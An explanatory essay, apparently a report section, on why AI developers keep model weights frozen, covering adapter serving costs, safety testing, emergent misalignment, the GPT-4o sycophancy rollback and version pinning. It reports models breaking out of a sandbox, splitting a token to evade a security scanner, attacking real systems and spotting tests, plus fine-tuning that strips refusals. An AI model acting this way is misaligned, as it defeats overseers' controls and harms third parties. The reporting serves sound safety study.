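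In that test, a few adapters received most of the traffic, which is common when businesses offer adapted models to many customers. Personal adapters would probably spread the traffic more evenly, so the server would less often have the right one in memory. Customers' adapters also differ in size. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) used real traffic records to show that mixing adapters of different ranks slows the whole group, and that placing them carefully reduces the number of chips needed by up to 50%.

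Personal adapters also prevent users from sharing one cached copy of the system prompt, because each adapter changes the intermediate results that are cached. For a thousand people and a 10,000-token prompt, separate copies take up about 3.3 TB in Llama 3 70B, roughly three times as much as the adapters. The company can save memory by storing fewer copies, but it then has to process the prompt again for people without one.

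An adapter can save context as well as use it up. Engram, a start-up that trains a separate model for each team, mostly through several kinds of adapter, works with the software companies Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Its founders told Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that such a model can use 100 tokens to answer some questions that would take a frontier model without the team's knowledge 100,000. In Llama 3 70B, 100,000 tokens of cache take up about 33 GB while the server answers, and an adapter takes up 1 GB. The founders sell this service, and their claim concerns their best examples. Engram needs access to the weights, so it works mainly with open-weight models, and it starts with teams because they have more material than individuals.

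However long it is trained, a rank-64 adapter can change a layer's output along only 64 directions out of 8,192. Raising the rank adds directions, but also memory and computation, until the adapter is as large as the layer. For a house style, a set of file-naming rules or the facts about one team, 64 directions may well be plenty, since a gigabyte of weights is far more data than a person writes in a lifetime.

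Larger changes tend to go into the full weights. Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi 2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, by training it further on code at close to pretraining scale and then with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Nobody has established whether an adapter can hold what one employee learns in a year of work. If it can, Patel's penalty doesn't apply, but if the model needs changes throughout its weights to learn the job, the penalty applies in full.

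### Updates that everyone receives

A shared update does not interfere with batching, because all users still run on the same weights. The company does have to send the new weights to its servers and rebuild the caches computed with the old ones.

Sending new weights to servers is fast. Reinforcement learning already needs this step, because the chips that generate the model's attempts must receive new weights after nearly every round of training. Moonshot's tool copies the weights from ordinary computer memory to a chip and broadcasts them to all servers at once, and each server keeps the part it needs. The tool sends the model in pieces of up to 8 GB, so a server doesn't need room for a second copy. Updating Kimi-K2 took 14.4 seconds on 16 chips and 16.0 seconds on 256, according to *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0*, and about 20 seconds on thousands.

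Other groups have gone faster. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) cut the update time for the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2 by letting machines send weights directly to one another. The vLLM project (2026), which develops a widely used serving program, reported 7.53 seconds on 48 machines with eight H100s each.

Sending new weights to servers is harder when the servers are far away. Cursor trained Composer 2 in one cluster and generated the attempts it learned from in distant clusters. Every 5 to 15 minutes, a training step produced a new one-terabyte set of weights. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the servers, explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that each step changes only some of the weights, so sending just the differences took about a twentieth of the data. The transfer usually finished in under a minute, and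 a server paused for perhaps 30 seconds to switch to the new weights. Every few hours, Cursor uses the same method to update the model its customers use.

A server that pauses for 30 seconds to update every five hours loses less than 0.2% of its time. With an update every ten minutes it would lose 5%, which a company might still accept, and with one every minute it would lose half. A company can also update its servers in turn so that no user notices the pause, though it then runs two versions at once for a short time.

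The other expense is rebuilding the caches. After a switch, the server should reprocess each open conversation, because its stored results came from the old weights. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at half that speed, would process a 10,000-token conversation in just under 3 seconds, at a cost of about 0.16 cents. For a million open conversations, that is roughly $1,600 per update. Updating every five hours would cost $2.7 million a year, about 2% of the $120 million cost of even the very small training runs in the earlier example. Coding sessions are often much longer, and would raise the cost more than in proportion to their length.

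A company could avoid some of this by letting conversations finish on the old weights, or by keeping the old cache and accepting a slight mismatch with the new weights. Li and colleagues did something similar when they dropped an adapter partway through a reply and kept using the cache it had produced. The loss was small on some tasks but not on others, so a developer would have to test this on its own model.

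Serving costs are a strong reason not to give each user a separate, continually changing copy of a frontier model. They are a much weaker reason not to give each user an adapter. Many companies already serve hundreds of adapters, although serving one for each of a million users would need more memory and better scheduling than published systems have shown. Serving costs are hardly a reason to avoid updating the weights that all users share. If a developer keeps the same weights for a year when its tools could replace them in under a minute, it must have other reasons.

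## Why the model that was tested must be the model that ships

A developer can load new weights onto its servers in under a minute, but it needs much longer to find out how the new model behaves. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its hundreds of billions of weights, so testers have to run it on many questions and tasks and examine its output. Their results are evidence about the weights they ran. If the developer then changes the weights, it releases a model it has not tested.

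One argument for freezing has three premises. First, a safety test is evidence about one set of weights. Second, a small update can change dangerous behaviour, including behaviour the developer did not mean to change. Third, good testing takes time and skilled people. If all three hold, a developer should keep the weights fixed between rounds of testing. Amodei has also remarked that fixed weights make alignment easier, meaning the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

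The need to test a model before release doesn't require its weights to stay frozen for any particular length of time. A company that could test a model properly in an afternoon could replace its weights every afternoon, provided that each set passed the release gate, the tests and approvals required before public use. The argument is strongest against a model that changes with every conversation, or a million personal copies that each learn separately, because nobody could test every version before someone used it.

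### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the first premise with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers ask it for malware and it refuses. They find that it gives limited help with known security holes, with suitable warnings, and writes secure code by default. These findings still apply as long as CodeBot's weights stay fixed.

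Now suppose that CodeBot's weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Over six months, security researchers discuss software weaknesses with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other programmers, many of them honest people in a hurry, object when it refuses a request. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. CodeBot may also become cautious with questions worded like a safety test and less cautious with the rest, so a later test would not show how it handles ordinary requests.

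These are thought experiments, and the last also applies to frozen models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews studies which found that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models do so more reliably. Learning during use adds another difficulty, because a model that trains on every interaction also trains on its tests, and frequent testing could teach it to pass them.

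Outside testers have a similar problem when a developer replaces the weights without changing the model's name. A government safety institute's report on a model is useful only if the public gets the model it tested. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the tests, and anyone relying on the first result would have had no warning.

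### Updates that weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed how much damage a small update can do. Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two models that their developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned each model, then gave it 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that got a 5.

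Training on ten harmful examples, repeated five times, raised the rate of harmful responses in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than 20 cents. In Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50% after only five training steps. Those examples were a deliberate attack, but a single pass of training on harmless data also weakened refusals. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

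| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each collection. They suggest that the damage may come from catastrophic forgetting, which can affect refusals as well as facts, or from a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Nearly every request in these collections gets a helpful answer, so training on them makes the model less likely to refuse.

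Rehearsal helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples, it was 22.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

Researchers still find the effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned several families of models on one harmless task after another and found that refusals, truthfulness and common sense all got worse. The examples that pushed the weights hardest caused most of the damage, and leaving them out preserved much more of the safety training while the models still learned the tasks. Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on Python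 problems made a model better at programming but more prone to stereotypes, and training on medical questions made it less truthful whichever standard method the researchers used to choose the data. In one of the paper's four settings, however, fine-tuning improved the behaviour that the researchers were trying to protect.

A developer updating its own model would normally include safety examples in the training and check the result, so these experiments probably overstate the damage a careful company would do to its model by accident. They still show that an update needs testing even when its purpose and data are harmless.

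### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals make a model more willing to do what a harmful user asks. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in general, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In a 2025 study, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

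In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. After fine-tuning models on these answers, they asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Correct answers caused no misalignment, while wrong answers caused it in every field, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

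To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to extract about 2.1 million of them. One feature was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters, and it grew stronger in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. A plausible account is that a model learns to write as many kinds of character from the fiction, arguments and satire in its pretraining data. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, making a nasty character more likely would be an easy way to lower the error, and the model would pick up the character's other habits too.

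Developers can miss this problem if they look only at a model's replies. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct ones and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. But the character feature had already risen noticeably when only 5% of the answers were wrong, and at that level the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

On this measure, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although some other bad behaviours didn't fully return to their earlier level.

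Later studies disagree about how common and how stable the effect is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found it in every model and field it covered, at rates from 16.67% to 35%. In an earlier study that Kaplan cites, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and got misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% without the training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found the effect strongly in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights but hardly at all in smaller versions. In the large model, it almost vanished as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64. Another group that Kaplan cites saw the effect grow with adapter size in a different kind of model.

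*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) offers the strongest grounds for doubt. Its experiments first suggested that a few good examples fixed the problem almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. With the lengths evened out, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. The scoring is also unstable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes considerably when the same replies are scored with a different AI judge or cut-off.

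This disagreement is a reason for developers to test updates. If something as minor as the length of the answers can determine whether a model becomes misaligned, developers can't rule out the problem by reading the training data. The data doesn't have to look bad, either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, once with the most upvoted human answers and once with the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

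The usual experiments train models mainly on sabotaged code, so they are still far from an ordinary product update. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural human writing made a model broadly misaligned only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. The second premise is therefore true as stated, because a small update *can* change dangerous behaviour, but nobody has shown that small updates usually do.

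### Changes that a test can miss

Kaplan's own experiment shows how an update can change a model without changing its test results. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. He then gave the models a set of harmful requests and asked them about self-interest and oversight, such as whether they would accept being stopped.

Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5 9B, which reasons in writing before it answers, seemed unaffected until the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose, which matched readings of the model's internal activity. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and filling the reasoning space with meaningless text hid roughly half as much.

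Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and OpenAI shortened it by accident in GPT-5.2 Thinking. If an earlier update had left a hidden change of this kind, shortening the reasoning could have exposed users to it without any further change to the weights. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. However, his models are far smaller than frontier ones, and he caused the changes on purpose.

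An overall score can also hide a problem. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, because the shift was concentrated in a few of them. He also describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more widely. Extra safety training on chat questions made its chat answers look fine, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

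### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release gate involved a routine update to GPT-4o, a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update was the fifth major one since the model's launch in May 2024, and it made GPT-4o so eager to please that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

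OpenAI makes such an update by repeating post-training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each reply for qualities like correctness, safety and whether users like it. Staff develop and test many small adjustments separately, then combine the successful ones into a single candidate.

In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

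A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback counts half as much as the main signal, the totals are:

honest: 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

flattering: 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15

Training then favours honesty. If feedback counts as much as the main signal, the totals become 1.5 and 1.6, and training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

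The candidate generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experienced employees who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and launched the model.

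The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which the company considered a possible risk to mental health. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

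Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and considered adding a trial phase for volunteers. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

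OpenAI shipped the model it had tested, so keeping to that rule didn't prevent the failure. The testing was at fault because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, which made it poorly suited to revealing that the training had overvalued them. The episode supports the second premise, since a few adjustments that each looked beneficial combined to produce a harmful model.

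Fixed versions made the recovery easier. OpenAI had a previous version of GPT-4o that people had used for weeks, and it could put everyone back on it in a day. If the model's weights had changed with every click, the company would have had to choose among many earlier states, most of them untested.

### When developers test again, and how long it takes

Developers don't run every test on every new set of weights. According to OpenAI's 2025 description of its process, the company checked models that might be at the frontier for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour in frontier models and risky new products.

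The companies' safety frameworks have used similar thresholds for when to test. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models and smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

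These triggers track what a model can do, but the fine-tuning experiments mostly weakened the limits on what it will do. Fine-tuning on ten examples also adds practically nothing to a model's effective compute, so a compute threshold would miss the kind of change that Qi and colleagues measured. The GPT-4o update was the same sort of problem, and OpenAI responded by making its ordinary behaviour tests stricter.

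Testing for such changes takes many answers, because a model answers differently each time. If testers ask *n* independent questions and see no harmful reply, they can be 95% confident only that

harmful rate < 3 ÷ *n*

If a model gives a thousand harmless replies in testing, its rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean up to three million harmful replies in a week with a billion replies. Detecting a difference between two versions takes even more testing. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned replies from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. Testers would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

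However, automated questions of this kind are cheap. Testing eight behaviours, with reasoning on and off, would take 64,000 replies. At 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the replies would cost about $320, and a developer with many chips could generate them in minutes. The third premise would be weak if testing involved nothing else.

Tests that involve long tasks or people take longer. Anthropic regularly gives new models cybersecurity exercises before release, and the individual runs it has described lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A developer can start many runs at once, but each one still takes as long as the model needs to finish. A developer that replaced the weights every five hours would be two to seven versions ahead by the time one such run ended. Staff also need time to try the model, experts need time to attack it, and managers need time to decide what a worrying result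 means. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. GPT-4o received its five major updates in less than a year, an average of about one every ten weeks.

Government testing also needs a fixed model. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The access makes sense only if the weights officials examine are close to the ones the public receives. A company that changed its weights every five hours would go through 144 versions in 30 days. It could still submit only its major models, but someone would then have to define which updates are minor.

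### Failures that fixed weights do not prevent

A frozen model can still behave in ways its testers never saw, because tools, memory and the length of the task affect what it does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed.

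In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get round the scanner.

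OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions and can stop the session. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

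Anthropic had a more serious failure, in which models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, according to its review of four incidents. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that its tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality. It says that building tests that reliably represent real use is an open research problem.

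*SafetyDrift* (2026), a small study, also suggests that tasks and tools matter more than weights. Agents built on Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku broke safety rules at about the same rate on the same kinds of task: 60% for both in handling data, and 100% for both in research communications. But Haiku completed only 19 runs, too few to rule out a difference.

The objection shows that freezing isn't enough. A test result applies to weights under particular conditions, including the tools, the reasoning setting and the length of the work, and a developer who changes those conditions substantially needs new tests too. Freezing the weights still matters, because a developer investigating a failure needs to run the same model again. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents, altered the evidence in front of them, and compared what they did. Mythos 5 kept attacking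 as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, it committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If the weights had been changing throughout, neither the restarts nor the comparison would have tested a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the same point about responsibility, arguing that after an accident with a model that learns in use, it is harder to tell whether the original training, the later learning or an interaction between the two caused it.

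### When staying fixed is the risk

The opposite objection is that freezing makes a model less safe over time. *Position* argues that fixed systems that use reinforcement learning get worse after release because the world changes, partly through the system's own actions, and goals and safety rules change too. The decline continues until people step in to retrain the system, and the paper considers both the decline and the intervention to be safety risks. In the paper's demonstration, a simulated pendulum slowly rusts. A controller with fixed settings eventually fails, while one that keeps learning copes with the added friction.

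Language models go out of date in ways that affect safety. A coding assistant whose training text predates the discovery of a security hole may keep recommending the vulnerable code. A developer can often deal with this without changing the weights, by adding a warning to the context or blocking the code with a filter. If that isn't enough, the developer can train and test new weights. Staleness is therefore a reason to speed up testing so that weights can be replaced more often, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

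*Position* acknowledges that its argument is also limited to systems that receive a reliable reward signal after release. A controller balancing a pendulum has one, because it can measure whether the pendulum is upright. User clicks are a much less reliable guide to safety, as the GPT-4o update showed. *Position* advises companies to keep testing a system that learns and to keep a fallback they can switch to if it misbehaves. That fallback is only useful if someone has tested it and it hasn't changed since.

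Some proposals would let a deployed model change, but only within limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring the model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers approved, with new tests if it goes further. It also suggests logging what the model learns, keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from those that learn, and replacing one-off approval with continuous monitoring by regulators. It is hard to choose what to measure, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes studies in which safety held for several training steps and then failed rapidly, so a model could be well inside its limit one step before the failure. *In-Cell Learning* keeps every weight within a tiny interval around its released value, which lets an operator undo an update exactly.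 But when one update that had already gone wrong in training was forced back inside those intervals, the model still predicted text very badly, and the paper doesn't claim that tests of the original model apply to an updated one. Readings of a model's internal activity may give better warning, since in the experiments by Wang and by Kaplan they changed before the answers did. Such checks could run after every update, though they depend on researchers already knowing which features to watch.

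## Why customers need a version that stays the same

A developer can test an update against its own list of behaviours, but it can't test the products that other companies have built on the model. Those companies use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text and receive a reply. Many have designed their software around how one version answers, so even a better model may cause problems for them.

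### What people build on one version

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort letters. Staff spend weeks finding a prompt that makes the model answer with one word in square brackets, and write a program that reads the word and forwards the letter. They test the system on a thousand old letters, and the compliance department approves it based on the results. If the developer then changes the weights and the model starts to capitalise the word, the program may not recognise it.

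GPT-4 changed in this way between March and June 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked both versions for a yes or no in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time, but the June version complied only 0.5% of the time because it kept capitalising the first letter.

An update can also break a product when the average score barely moves or even rises, because the change in score is only the difference between the number of newly right and newly wrong answers. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between the two versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Up to 14% of its answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong, with nearly as many going the other way. On a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two points overall but failed some that it had solved in March. The insurer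 can't tell from an average which of its letters the new version will misread, so it has to repeat its tests.

Formal approvals add to the work that must be repeated when a model changes. *In-Cell Learning* argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification, not computing time, because the owner has to renew every approval tied to the old weights. This argument supports the method the paper promotes, which is meant to ease the problem, but a hospital or bank that must document which model it validated would probably agree.

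Researchers depend on fixed versions too. Other scientists can check a published result about a model only while they can still run that model.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Developers let customers choose between two kinds of model name. A snapshot name, such as gpt-4-0314, always refers to the version released on that date. An alias, such as gpt-4 in 2023, points to whichever version the developer currently prefers. On 27 June 2023 OpenAI moved its aliases, which its announcement called "the stable model names", to the June versions, so a company using an alias got different weights without changing its code.

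Chen and colleagues compared the two snapshots directly. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks among likely tokens, to a low 0.1. For GPT-4 they found:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
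| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that needed several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion questions that it was willing to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The June version wrote more correct code, but it added formatting marks that stopped the code from running, although the prompt had asked for code only. The same update helped on the Wikipedia questions, where the March version had sometimes found the right answer but caused an error by not putting it in the form that the surrounding software required.

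The first version of the paper was seriously flawed because it tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its result, a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described testing 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", and neither did the divisions needed to check. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost ability. They also objected that the code score penalised the June version for output meant to be helpful.

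The table's figures come from a revised version, which added composite numbers and the score for cleaned-up code. The two sides still disagree about how well the March version could recognise primes, and the choice of numbers may explain why. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so a model could not succeed by checking whether a number was even.

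The dispute matters less to customers than it seems to, because a program that can't read the model's reply fails whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves. The programmer Simon Willison, who also doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, complained that the platform changed in undocumented ways every few months, and said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (reprinted on his blog, Willison 2023).

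### What developers promise now

In July 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that an update could make a model worse at some tasks, and said this was why it let customers pin a version. It promised not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. After complaints it also kept the March snapshots available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023).

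Pinning is now a standard service, but customers have to read model names carefully. For Anthropic's models before the 4.6 generation, a name without a date is an alias. From that generation on, the undated name is itself a snapshot, and Anthropic says it changes neither the weights nor the configuration behind it. Google uses "latest" for an alias, and on 19 May 2026 it pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). OpenAI's chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use of its API.

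No snapshot lasts for ever. Developers announce a retirement date, and after it requests to the old model fail.

| Developer | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised versions, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 of August 2025: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |

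Google Cloud lists release and retirement dates for its Gemini models, though it had not set a retirement date for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Companies can weaken these promises. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered at least six months' notice. The company now offers 60 days, although it also promises to keep each new model available for at least a year after release. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, half the notice its current policy promises for general models. A customer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its schedule lists no reason in this case. Customers who fine-tuned one of these models lose their own version on the same day as the base model.

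Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. Each version in service takes up chips, and one with few users runs with partly empty batches. The company acknowledges that users must migrate and that researchers lose models they were comparing. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but researchers can't run experiments on a model while its weights are in storage.

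Some people prefer the old model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026).

### Why fixed weights do not give fixed answers

Even with a pinned snapshot, a customer normally won't get the same answer to the same question every time, because the program draws each token partly at random. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the answers should be identical.

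In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

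The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1230 + 4 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. Chips do many such additions for each token, and the way they divide up the work depends on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

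He and colleagues found that a server gives exactly the same result whenever it receives exactly the same batch, so the variation did not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had believed. They rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix made the software slower. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of their two versions. LMSYS has since built the same approach into its serving program, as *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

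Rounding can affect a system's accuracy as well as its wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that accuracy can change with the batch size, the number of chips and the chip model. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length, since an early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

Most businesses can accept some variation in a model's text. An insurer that uses a model to sort letters needs it to sort the same share correctly next month, and fixed weights can deliver that even if individual answers vary. To tell a real change from ordinary variation, the insurer has to know how much an unchanged model varies. When Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June one. Kaplan recommends starting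 any drift test with such a comparison, and found that most of the noise came from the model rather than the AI judge scoring it. A customer who wants a more precise measurement should therefore ask more questions before paying for a better judge.

Identical output matters more to an engineer tracing a fault or a scientist repeating an experiment. Model developers don't always offer it. Anthropic, for example, has removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API and advises customers to use the prompt to guide the model instead.

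### When the servers are at fault

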